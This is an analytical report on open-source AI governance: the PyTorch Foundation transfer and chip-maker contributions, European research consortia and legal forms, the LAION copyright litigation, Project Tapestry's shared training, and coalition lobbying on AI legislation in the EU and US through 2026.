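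The project as a whole gained little from the transfer. Yue and Nagle describe the net change as a very small increase in one passage and as no increase in another. Either way, the transfer did not bring the surge of work that the publicity had suggested.

To separate the effect of the transfer from other changes, Yue and Nagle compared chip makers with groups that should have reacted less. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change over time from another's. Chip makers' activity rose 9.4 percentage points more than unaffiliated people's and 11.5 points more than users'.

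OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the announcement, which could have given chip makers another reason to work on AI software. Yue and Nagle therefore added TensorFlow, a rival framework that Google still controlled, to the comparison. Chip makers and users both became less active on TensorFlow, at similar rates. After accounting for this, PyTorch's chip makers were still 9.8 points ahead.

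### Why chip makers responded

A chip maker must write versions of PyTorch's basic mathematical operations for its hardware and keep them working as PyTorch changes. If Meta had dropped support for a company's chips, most of that work would have lost its value. An application developer depends only on PyTorch's general commands, which Meta could not easily change without upsetting everyone.

Interviews support this explanation. A developer at one company told Osborne and colleagues that the company's "very first goal" was to make PyTorch work well on its own chips. Before the transfer, PyTorch's maintainers held closed meetings with developers from selected companies, where they discussed upcoming releases and priorities. Meta also wanted PyTorch to run well on the companies' hardware, so Meta and these companies depended on each other. Linux Foundation staff later told Yue and Nagle that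 companies brought concerns about chip support to the new governing board.

Nvidia was the only chip maker whose contributions fell. It led the market and had worked on PyTorch for years, so it probably had little to fear from Meta. Yue and Nagle suggest that shared governance may also have reduced Nvidia's own influence, and therefore its reason to contribute.

Paying for a founding board seat doesn't seem to explain which companies contributed more after the PyTorch Foundation was announced. Microsoft and Amazon were founding members but did not increase their contributions. Chip makers outside the founding board increased their activity by about 15 percentage points. Yue and Nagle write that chip makers on the board became less active, but their estimates imply a rise of about five points.

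### What one transfer can show

The pattern fits the hold-up argument well, because few other explanations would predict a large response from chip makers and none from users. Yue and Nagle also checked whether chip makers were just replacing Meta's departing staff. They divided the code into 158 areas and found that outside companies tended to contribute less where Meta had cut back, whereas replacement would have led them to contribute more.

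Chip makers outside the founding board were already about ten points more active during the transition, before the public announcement, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to the transfer. Some of them may have heard about the transfer privately, but Yue and Nagle have no record of which companies did. If most had not, something else must have started the increase.

Meta also kept a majority of the board's votes for the first year, which covers the whole period that Yue and Nagle studied after the announcement. They write that Meta could no longer set PyTorch's direction alone, but it still could on matters that came to a board vote. Chip makers therefore can't have been responding to equal votes, though they may have been responding to a promise of shared control or to Meta's loss of the trademark.

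The Linux Foundation took technical control of only the main part of PyTorch's code. Google worked mostly in a separate extension, so some of the chip makers' increase took place outside the code the foundation controlled. When Yue and Nagle looked at the main code alone, their estimate of the increase relative to TensorFlow fell from 9.8 to 6.3 points and was only weakly significant. They found no clear effect on the number of commits to that code. They call these results equivalent to their main ones, which seems to overstate the similarity.

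TensorFlow is also an imperfect comparison because it was declining relative to PyTorch. Yue and Nagle found very few people who switched, but a chip maker could still have moved money from TensorFlow to PyTorch by shrinking one team and hiring another.

The study is still decent evidence that shared ownership can encourage companies to contribute when their products depend closely on a project. It provides much less evidence on whether Meta lost control, because it measures contributions rather than decisions. A chip maker that sends twice as many engineers to PyTorch may gain influence, or it may be doing more unpaid maintenance on software that Meta still controls. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the study's design or analysis.

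### What donors say they want

PyTorch is the best-known donation but not a typical one. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines 43 AI software projects that organisations gave to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. The donors ranged from startups to IBM, Samsung and Tencent. Osborne read 40 of the donors' pitches to the foundation and 37 blog posts about the donations, surveyed maintainers from 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

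All 16 survey respondents said that attracting new contributors was an important reason for the donation. Wider adoption was important to 88%, the move to open governance to 81%, and influence over industry standards to 63%. Many respondents regarded open governance as a way to get the other benefits. A maintainer of ONNX-MLIR, a tool that prepares AI models to run on different hardware, expected to benefit from "a community helping us achieve our own goals".

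Several answers fit the hold-up argument. A maintainer of Ludwig, which began at Uber, said companies preferred not to contribute to a project that a possible competitor had started. Clients of the consultancy behind Kedro, a tool for organising data-science code, asked what would happen to Kedro if the consultancy's team disappeared.

Donations are not always a corporate strategy, and other motives had little to do with rivals. The Ludwig maintainer was leaving the company and wanted the project to survive. Kedro's maintainers wanted to use chat services that their employer restricted. Developers had pushed for the donation in 38% of the surveyed projects, while managers had made the decision in 44%.

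The donors did not always get the help they wanted. A Kedro maintainer had rejected outside contributions because they were not good enough, and Ludwig's maintainer said newcomers needed training, which takes the company's time and money. A maintainer of Elyra, a set of tools for building AI workflows, said that in practice projects "are still driven by the main inventors". This is one person's impression, but the maintainer had donated a project and had no obvious reason to play down the results.

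These reasons may be incomplete. Company policies could have kept some maintainers from answering, and few companies would tell a researcher that they hope to ruin a competitor. Maintainers of other projects suggested that Meta had this motive, and one called the PyTorch donation "a death knell to TensorFlow". But no PyTorch maintainer answered the survey, so this is speculation by outsiders.

Osborne also worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor during the study, although a British public research council funded the research. The job began as a summer internship, according to the acknowledgements in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study. The connection probably made it easier to reach maintainers, but it may also have made them more polite about the foundation. Osborne told them that the research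 was independent and let them check their quotations.

### Who does the work under a foundation

In older projects, a few companies can still do most of the work after years of formal neutrality. OpenStack, software for running cloud-computing services, belongs to an independent foundation. Yet Osborne and colleagues cite research by Yuxia Zhang and colleagues which found that about 10% of the companies involved made 80% of the commits, and add that 20% of the companies employed 80% of the contributors. They also cite a study which found that IBM continued to dominate projects in Eclipse, a set of programming tools it started, long after it had set up a foundation for them.

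The OpenStack figure shows concentration but not control by one company. If 200 companies took part in a project, 10% of them would be 20 rivals, who can check one another. The Eclipse finding gives more reason to doubt that foundations reduce one company's control, because the original owner remained dominant.

A dominant contributor may simply be the company that cares most about the software. But it could slow the project by reassigning its staff, and the other contributors might have too few experienced people to take over. Volunteers may also stay away if they feel they are working for the dominant company for free.

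Newer AI projects often publish figures that do not show whether one company still has control. *Project Update*, a presentation by Smith, a core maintainer of the PyTorch Foundation project vLLM, reports more than 2,000 contributors from over 50 major companies. It does not give each company's share of the work, so these totals could be the same whether one company made 80% of the changes or ten made 8% each.

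A company's share of commits can understate its influence. Osborne and colleagues found that owners of AI software sometimes pay other companies to do development work. A contractor's commits look like outside participation, but the owner may have chosen the task. A better test of neutrality in development would consider commits along with who can approve changes, who employs those people, and how often they accept changes that their own employer opposes.

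### Power that a software foundation does not reach

The researchers David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue more broadly that open AI can strengthen the largest companies instead of spreading their power. As Osborne summarises this line of work, a company that releases free tools can set industry standards, collect improvements from outsiders and shape how researchers and developers everywhere work. The scarce resources AI needs, such as chips, data, skilled staff and computing centres, stay with the companies that already have them.

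On this view, even if PyTorch became perfectly neutral, the same few companies would still decide who can train a large model. PyTorch's success may even help them, because free software can increase demand for the paid computing it runs on. One developer told Osborne and colleagues that Amazon's cloud business had a reason to work on PyTorch because people want to train their models on its servers.

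Companies reply that their gain need not be anyone else's loss. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in 2023 that "Openness isn't altruism" and that it benefited Meta and many others. This is a fair answer to the objection that self-interest makes a release worthless, but it doesn't address Widder, West and Whittaker's concern about power, because a small company can benefit from PyTorch and still depend on a much larger one for computing.

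A stronger reply is that shared software can weaken a company's hold on hardware. PyTorch fully supported only Nvidia's graphics chips until March 2021, when it added official support for AMD's in a test version. After PyTorch's transfer to the foundation, nearly every chip maker except Nvidia contributed more. If this work lets developers switch chips without rewriting their programs, it eases one of the bottlenecks that the critics worry about. But AMD's support came before the transfer, and the companies that gained include Google, Intel and Apple. More competition among large companies helps everyone who buys computing, but it falls short of giving ordinary developers a say.

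Large companies seem to regard open AI as a threat as well as an opportunity. A leaked Google memo from 2023 warned that open-source systems would out-compete both Google and OpenAI. It advised Google to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us", which is almost exactly what the critics accuse such companies of doing.

The criticism is most convincing for models. When Osborne's study appeared in 2024, companies had donated plenty of AI software to foundations, but no models for open governance. Osborne suggests this may be because models cost more to develop and maintain, and nobody has an established way to govern them jointly. The evidence that foundations encourage outside investment therefore comes from tools for building AI and may not apply to models.

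## Public consortia and legal forms outside the United States

Some European organisations build models together, often with public money, rather than relying on a company to donate one. Their legal forms do not follow the American division between charities and trade associations.

### Four European forms

| Form | Who decides | Who owns the assets | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| German registered association | The members' meeting, which normally elects the board | The association | The association, normally not its members |
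| Belgian international nonprofit association | A general assembly and a board, with votes as the statutes provide | The association | The association, normally not its members |
| Grant consortium | The partners, under their contracts | Each partner owns what it produces | Each partner |
| European Digital Infrastructure Consortium | An assembly in which EU states hold most votes | The consortium | The consortium; members normally risk only their contributions |

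Seven founders can set up a German registered association, or e.V., by adopting statutes and entering it in a court's register. The association can then own a web address, employ people and sign contracts, which makes the form practical for volunteers. A tax office decides separately whether the association serves the public, and this affects how it is taxed. LAION, which publishes datasets for AI research, and Bitkom, which lobbies for digital companies, are both registered associations. An association with charitable tax status may pursue political aims only in support of its charitable purpose, so a German coalition that wanted to do both research and heavy lobbying might need two associations.

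A Belgian international nonprofit association needs a purpose of international benefit and a royal decree. Its members can come from any country, and its statutes can give different classes of member different voting rights, which suits a body whose members pay different fees. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, moved its legal home from the United States to Brussels and took this form in 2021.

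A grant consortium is a group of organisations that sign a grant agreement with a public funder and usually a second contract with one another. It is not a legal person, so it can't own a trademark or employ anyone. A coordinator passes on the money and reports to the funder, but has only as much authority over the other partners as the contracts give it. Under the EU's standard terms, partners jointly own results they produced together and cannot separate. Such results could include a model. If one partner drops out, the others must get its work done without extra money.

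Three or more EU states can ask the European Commission to create a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body for shared digital projects. Companies and universities may join, but the states keep the majority. An EDIC can outlast any one grant and can join a grant consortium as a partner. AI Sweden, a centre for applied AI, lists one EDIC, the Alliance for Language Technologies in France, among its partners in the language-model project OpenEuroLLM.

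### LAION in court

A copyright case against LAION shows how much a coalition's purpose can matter. In the second half of 2021, LAION built a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. The dataset contains links to the images, not copies of them, but LAION had to download each image so that software could check whether it matched its description. One was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke on the website of a stock photo agency, which banned automated programs.

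Kneschke asked LAION to remove his images, and LAION answered that it held only links to them. He then sued LAION for copying the images. According to TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court*, LAION did not deny making a copy but relied on exceptions in German copyright law.

Two of these exceptions cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information such as patterns. Section 44b lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rights holder has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Section 60d lets research organisations make copies for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. An organisation can qualify if it conducts scientific research and pursues non-commercial purposes.

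The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under the research exception. It did not decide whether the general exception also applied, but suggested that a ban written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable.

The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and held that both exceptions protected LAION. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, gives the reasons for the ruling. Comparing an image with its description was already data mining, whatever anyone later did with the dataset. The agency's ban did not count as an opt-out because Kneschke had not shown that it was machine-readable in 2021. Building the dataset was also applied research because the process was methodical, open to checking by others and aimed at future knowledge.

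Commercial AI companies could also use the dataset, but the German appeal court did not count this against LAION. It reasoned that an open-source approach makes results available to everyone, including companies. The IRS has often rejected this argument on similar facts when American software groups applied for charitable status, although the German court was deciding a copyright claim rather than a tax exemption.

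A research organisation that works with a private company still loses the protection of Section 60d if the company has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The Regional Court found that Kneschke had not proved this about LAION. Some of LAION's members had paid jobs at AI companies, but that alone did not make the companies' work LAION's own. An association's claim to protection would be much harder to defend if a sponsor chose most of its board and received each dataset months early. European copyright law thus gives research coalitions a reason not to sell the kind of early access that the AI Alliance's trade association has offered its members.

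LAION's win did not depend on its being a registered association. A university could have used the same research exception, while Bitkom, which is also a registered association, probably could not. The appeal did not depend on LAION's research purpose either, since the general exception also covered the copying. The research exception would matter more for a dataset built today, because many websites now publish machine-readable opt-outs from the general exception. The association did protect the volunteers who built the dataset, because Kneschke sued LAION instead of them, and BigScience's volunteers had no such protection.

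The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to AFP's report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a copy, leaving the question of whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

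The court will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It may not be a final ruling, because the judges must refer open questions of EU law to the European Court of Justice, as Koch explained.

An adviser to the European Court of Justice has taken a position that would help LAION. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Maciej Szpunar concluded that the EU's general mining exception usually covers AI training. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains that developers would still need lawful access and could not take works from obvious pirate sites. Szpunar considered the Budapest court's questions about training inadmissible and answered them only for completeness, so the European court may not rule on them. If it agrees with him, open projects will depend less on research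 status, except where rights holders have opted out.

### From OpenGPT-X to OpenEuroLLM

OpenGPT-X and OpenEuroLLM are grant-funded consortia that build language models for Europe. OpenGPT-X was a national project, and its grant agreement assigned each of its ten partners a package of work. OpenEuroLLM has twenty partners in several countries.

| | OpenGPT-X | OpenEuroLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 10, all German | 20, across Europe |
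| Lead | Fraunhofer IAIS | Charles University, Prague |
| Budget | About €14 million from the German economics ministry | €37.4 million, of which the EU pays roughly €20 million |
| Computing time | 800,000 chip-hours to train Teuken-7B | 4.5 million chip-hours granted in 2025 |
| Models | Teuken-7B, released in November 2024 | First models due in July 2026 |

Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap* gives the OpenEuroLLM budget and notes that it does not cover all related work and that computing is probably the largest expense. The figure for the computing time granted to OpenEuroLLM comes from slides by its coordinator, Jan Hajič. Computing hours are only roughly comparable across projects because the projects used different chips.

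The Fraunhofer society, which runs the institute that led OpenGPT-X, also takes part in OpenEuroLLM, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. OpenGPT-X's model, Teuken-7B, covers the EU's 24 official languages, and OpenEuroLLM plans a family of models that will cover them too. OpenEuroLLM also promises to publish the data and training resources along with the models.

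OpenEuroLLM's main difficulty has been getting computing time. Its partners include five public supercomputing centres, but it still had to apply for time on their machines. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes next step* reports that in December 2025 the project became the first in AI to gain strategic access to several European supercomputers at once. But in a March progress report (OpenEuroLLM, 2026), Hajič said that securing more computing for the final models remained a significant challenge.

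In effect, the EU approved OpenEuroLLM before anyone had secured all the computing it would need. A company with its own cluster can allocate staff, money and chips in one decision, while OpenEuroLLM has to win them through separate procedures. *OELLM's Deliverables* sets 31 July 2026 as the date for the project's first models and the dataset behind them. The final models are at greater risk of delay because they depend on computing time that the partners did not yet have in March.

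### Eclipse's Sovereign AI Foundation

The Eclipse Foundation launched the Sovereign AI Foundation, a European coalition, in September 2026. Its members compare how they use open-source AI, assess which suppliers they depend on, and write white papers and other guidance, but they do not train a model together. "Sovereign" here means that an organisation can control its data and change suppliers, even if some of its technology comes from abroad.

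The Eclipse Foundation's *Sovereign AI Foundation* describes the group as an industry collaboration open to eligible Eclipse members. Eclipse provides the legal framework and staff support, so the new foundation is probably a programme within Eclipse, despite its name. Members can contribute to Eclipse's AI projects and suggest requirements for them, but they do not govern the projects or set their technical plans. One of these projects, PanEval, tests models' abilities, safety and cybersecurity.

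AAIF's largest sponsors help decide which projects join it, whereas Eclipse's arrangement gives members no such vote. Eclipse's arrangement also gives members less reason to pay for development. A member that needs a missing feature still has to assign its own engineers to build it or persuade a project's maintainers to do so.

### How Project Tapestry shares training

The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry aims to let institutions in different countries train one model together without handing over their data.

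Each site trains a copy of the same base model on local data. It then sends its changed weights, or just the differences from the original, to a central coordinator. The coordinator merges the changes from all the sites into a new base model and sends it out for the next round. Each site can also adapt its own copy to local laws, languages or industries and keep that version for itself.

Suppose one of the model's billions of weights starts at 1.00. Training in India moves it to 1.10, and training in Australia moves it to 0.94. An equal average gives 1.02, but counting India's change three times as heavily gives 1.06. The formula therefore affects how much influence each country has over the model. Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Repo Guide* describes prototype code that sets a minimum quality for contributions and weights them in a way meant to prevent "capture", or control by one participant.

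Partners can choose to publish their data, let the consortium train on it without passing it on, keep it on their own machines and return only weights, or use it solely in their own version of the model. The Alliance promises on its event page, *Project Tapestry* (2026), that raw data will stay local "by design, not by agreement". This is true of the files, but a model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them later. Dean Wampler of IBM, who co-leads the architecture, said at an event in New York that this is one of the hard problems, according to the Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*.

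Eight working groups are preparing the technology and rules. The AI Alliance calls them provisional on the project's technical website. The base-model group will start from an existing open-weight model and plan a later move to "consortium-owned base models". The security group is studying how much private data the shared weights could leak. Another group has to work out how participants will make decisions and how to stop anyone taking control. The other five cover data, evaluation, infrastructure, deployment and local adaptation.

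Tapestry's roadmap lists memorandums of understanding among its initial commitments. Like letters of intent, these documents usually record plans without obliging anyone to supply chips or data. They let a university begin experiments before it signs a full contract, but the project cannot safely plan an expensive training run around them. The most concrete commitment came in June 2026, when BharatGen, a nonprofit that builds Indian language models with government support, agreed to anchor India's part in the project and help lead the work on distributed training.

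### The first results

The Alliance finished its first experiments on 1 September 2026. BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, and sites in Sydney and Virginia exchanged weights without moving their training data. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports the experiments' failures as well as their successes.

Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training the same made the result about a third worse. Frequent merging needs reliable networks, so it may be hardest for the poorer institutions that Tapestry hopes to include.

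Unequal equipment caused another problem. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from Australia. An institution can thus take part in a shared training run and gain little from its partner's work. The system did let sites continue training when a partner lost its connection.

The most awkward finding was that further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. This is awkward because culture is one of the main reasons for countries to take part. In June, the AI Alliance had announced progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. If that progress was measured with similar surveys, it may not have changed much for users.

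These experiments show that separate institutions can exchange weights across three countries, but not yet that such a group can build a better model than one well-equipped laboratory. The Alliance planned a small model, trained from scratch, for the end of 2026. A much larger effort would come no earlier than summer 2027 and depends on money, data and computing.

### Who could own, release or withdraw the model

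When the AI Alliance launched Tapestry, it said its charity would host the platform and the models the Alliance develops with it, and that a board of representatives from "major contributing organizations" would govern the project. In September, the roadmap still listed initial governance and a legal entity as work in progress.

The announcement did not define a "major" contributor. If the Alliance measures contributions in chips or money, the richest countries and companies could fill the board. Measuring data instead might favour a country such as India, while one seat per country would give small contributors more power. Each choice could produce a different model, because the board may have to decide how the coordinator weights each site's changes.

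Ownership of the weights is also unclear. Contributors keep their rights under the AI Alliance's rules for Managed Projects, but a merged model does not contain separate Indian and Australian parts that each side could take back, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. In practice, control would lie with whoever holds the master copy and the name, and decides what goes into the next version.

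Release decisions may fall to several bodies. The project's *Work Groups* page puts the evaluation group in charge of release gates, the tests a model must pass before publication. The Alliance usually licenses model weights under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, but its boards can approve exceptions, for example for safety reasons. If testers found that a new model could reproduce Indian medical records, India would want to stop the release even if every other partner wanted to go ahead. The other partners could outvote India under majority rule, so partners with sensitive data may need a veto over releases that could expose that data.

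Withdrawing a contribution would be difficult. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report*, Wampler proposes keeping a history of contributions so that the project can reverse individual updates. This works best soon after a merge. Once other sites have trained on the merged model, their updates also reflect the unwanted contribution, and removing it cleanly may require returning to an earlier version and repeating the work done since.

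Nobody can recall copies once they are published, and the Apache licence is irrevocable. This fits the aim of Christopher Nguyen, Tapestry's chief architect, who does not want participants to have things "yanked" from them when somebody else changes strategy. But it would also prevent a country from taking back knowledge it regretted sharing.

Basing the project in the United States creates another risk, because American law applies to the Alliance's charity. At the New York event, one speaker cited a recent suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable model as a reason for institutions to own their AI infrastructure. Partners could keep using weights they had already downloaded, but an American order or lawsuit could interrupt the hosting or the next round of merging. Keeping copies of the code and every model version in several countries would reduce this risk, as would agreeing on who takes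 over the coordinator if the charity has to stop.

### What public money changes

A consortium with public funding has less need to sell board seats or early access to companies. OpenEuroLLM includes companies as partners, but a university coordinates it, whereas Meta held a majority of the PyTorch Foundation's votes for the first year. OpenEuroLLM's grant also requires results by published dates, so outsiders can see when the project falls behind, while a company can cancel a model without telling anyone.

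Public funders, like other sponsors, have their own aims. The EU wants models that cover its official languages, comply with its laws and help European businesses. These goals are reasonable for European taxpayers but may leave out a community that no government represents. India and Vietnam want models that reflect their own institutions. National aims can bring money into Tapestry but also make it hard for the partners to agree on what the shared model should do.

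EU money covers only a little over half of OpenEuroLLM's stated budget, so the project depends on other funders for the rest.

Grant rules can slow a project because applicants have to commit to partners and tasks in advance, while training methods change within months. OpenGPT-X started in early 2022 and released Teuken-7B almost three years later. BigScience, which also used a public supercomputer but was led by Hugging Face, released a much larger model in about 18 months. Having a clear leader probably contributed as much to the difference as the source of funding did.

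The European Commission now also supports a company-led consortium. In February 2026, it launched a competition for an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, and it chose EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. Like OpenEuroLLM, EUROPA is to cover all 24 official EU languages. A single leading company may work faster than 20 partners, but public money alone will not stop it from dominating the project. Whether Domyn can do so will depend on what the consortium's contracts let it decide without the other members.

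## Lobbying in the name of open source

The AI Alliance, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI all help people build AI in the open, and have tried to influence the law. Their technical work makes them useful to legislators, who can ask them whether a proposed rule would work in practice. It also gives companies a reason to argue through a coalition, because "the open-source community" sounds more disinterested than a list of sponsors.

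### How coalitions reach lawmakers

A joint letter is the easiest way to lobby. Foundation Capital, which invests in startups that use open models, reports in its essay *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that the letter on open weights Jensen Huang publicised in July 2026 grew from 25 signers to more than 200 within about a week. A long list of signers shows that many organisations accept a text, but not how much they care about it.

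Government agencies also publish questions and invite replies. The US Commerce Department invited comments on open weights in 2024 and later advised against restricting them for the time being. The AI Alliance welcomed that advice. In May 2025, Open Forum for AI (2025), a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, answered a federal consultation on AI research strategy.

Briefings and paid lobbying are less public. A briefing may only explain how a model works, while a lobbyist follows a bill through its committees and proposes wording. Small changes in wording can matter a lot because the definition of a covered model determines who the rest of the law applies to. Public campaigns put pressure on politicians. In 2024, for example, an *Open Letter* asking California's governor to veto an AI bill collected signatures through an online form.

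### What disclosure shows

US federal law requires organisations that employ regular lobbyists to register and file quarterly reports. The reports must list the lobbyists, the bills or issues, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the organisation's lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000. Organisations don't have to name the legislators they met, publish the amendments they proposed or state whether they supported a bill, so a report can show that an association lobbied on an AI bill without showing which side it took.

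Some lobbying goes unreported because an employee usually counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time over three months. A chief executive who visits a few senators may therefore go unlisted.

The totals are also hard to compare because an association can choose which definition of lobbying to use. Suppose it spends $50,000 in a quarter on meetings with congressional staff and $30,000 on advertisements asking voters to call Congress. It would report $50,000 under the disclosure law's definition, or $80,000 under the tax code's, which includes appeals to the public.

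An association must name any member that pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards its lobbying and actively helps direct it. A public membership list usually satisfies this rule, but it doesn't show which members are in charge. The AI Alliance names ten companies on the Association's membership page but doesn't say how much each one pays.

In the EU's register, organisations that represent commercial interests give their yearly lobbying costs as a range, while other nonprofits give their budget and name their largest funders. The European Commission also publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists.

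Joint letters name their supporters but rarely disclose who drafted the text, who paid to promote it or what the signers ask for in private. Foundation Capital writes that OpenAI signed the July letter while reportedly lobbying against Chinese open models. The claim is second-hand and the firm has its own stake in the debate, and no one could confirm or refute it from a disclosure report that omits lobbying positions.

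### The EU AI Act

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for every developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt. Its draft exempted many open-source components from the AI Act but did not exempt foundation models. The argument was that faults in a foundation model can spread to every product built on it, whether or not the weights are free.

Six organisations responded with a joint paper that July, before the final negotiations (Open Future, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, 2023). They were EleutherAI, LAION, Hugging Face, GitHub, the think tank Open Future, and Creative Commons, which writes open licences. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the law might treat upstream projects as if they were commercial products.

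EleutherAI's paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* was most persuasive about how volunteers work. Parliament wanted developers to run a quality-management system, which a volunteer project could not staff, and to log energy use, which a project that borrows a computing cluster can't measure itself. It also wanted them to keep documents for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent almost three years without a legal entity to keep them.

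The signers did not ask for a complete exemption. They accepted risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency for all foundation models on the market. They made five requests:

| Request in 2023 | The law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | No formal definition, only a description in the explanatory text |
| Keep open development and public repositories outside the Act | A partial exemption, which does not cover uses such as high-risk systems |
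| Create an AI Office that works with open-source developers | An AI Office, with a separate advisory forum for outside groups |
| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | Real-world testing stays outside that exemption |
| Set lighter duties for most foundation models and stricter ones above a threshold | Two levels of duties, with some relief for open models on the lower level |

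The law gives no relief to open models on the higher level, those with systemic risk, as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* points out. On the lower level, it went further than the paper's signers had asked in one respect, by excusing most open models from technical documentation that the signers had been willing to accept.

This doesn't show that the paper changed the law. Several of its requests built on wording already in the drafts of Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states. France, Germany and Italy also pushed for lighter rules on foundation models late in the negotiations.

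### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks, write safety plans and be able to shut their models down.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from May 2024, objected most strongly to the bill's shutdown rule. As then drafted, the rule covered a model and everything derived from it, but a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The Alliance considered the bill's exemption for models without hazardous capabilities almost useless, because a model would not qualify if outside experts could add such a capability by further training.

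The Alliance wanted California to regulate risky uses of AI instead of model development. If the legislature kept the bill's structure, the Alliance wanted a workable exemption, duties limited to what developers could control, and specific exceptions for open source. It acknowledged that no openly available model had yet reached the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, but argued that the law would keep open development at its 2024 level.

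Many others opposed the bill. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies had signed a letter from Y Combinator, a startup investor. House Science Committee Democrats also warned the speaker of California's Assembly that the bill would give developers a reason to move to closed models.

Wiener replied that investors were misrepresenting the bill, for example by suggesting that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Opponents answered that its criminal penalties would still deter people and that its threshold could change to include startups. Supporters pointed out that it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train and mostly required tests that large companies had already promised. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell called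 the bill a bare minimum.

The legislature's changes to the bill met some of the Alliance's objections. The final version limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and dropped the disputed exemption. It contained no general exception for open source, and a developer could still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care and others caused harm with a modified model. The Alliance later said that its concerns remained.

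Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. The Alliance had made an argument similar to the first objection, but so had large companies, researchers and members of Congress. The second objection could have led to a law covering more open models.

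A year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown rule. By then, the Alliance's trade association was fighting a similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025.

### The American debate of 2026

Two concerns drove the debate in 2026. Some politicians wanted to limit American companies' use of Chinese models, while others wanted the government to be able to stop any dangerous model. A rule addressing one concern could easily affect the other, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

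In June, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) warned that new rules might ban open source by accident. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members proposed in July, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI, to let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

Huang's letter came out the next day. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks the government to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asks policymakers to protect ordinary distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The signers concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need capable models too.

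*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories and that, as leading sellers of closed models, they would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. OpenAI and Google signed the following day.

Anthropic did not sign, but replied that it had never advocated a ban. It called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they help competition. It asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It doubted that wide access would always help defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where somebody might make a virus much faster than others could make a vaccine. Foundation Capital argues that these demands amount to "something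 close" to a ban. Whether they do depends on what happens to a model that fails the tests, and on whether open developers could afford the testing.

The White House changed course several times. In early August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt from the White House's voluntary testing scheme. A week later, PYMNTS reported in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) that officials were preparing to include powerful open models. The administration finalised the scheme that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the published scheme, the coalitions could not check what they had won or lost.

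Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was also still considering a ban on Chinese open models in late August. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, says Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

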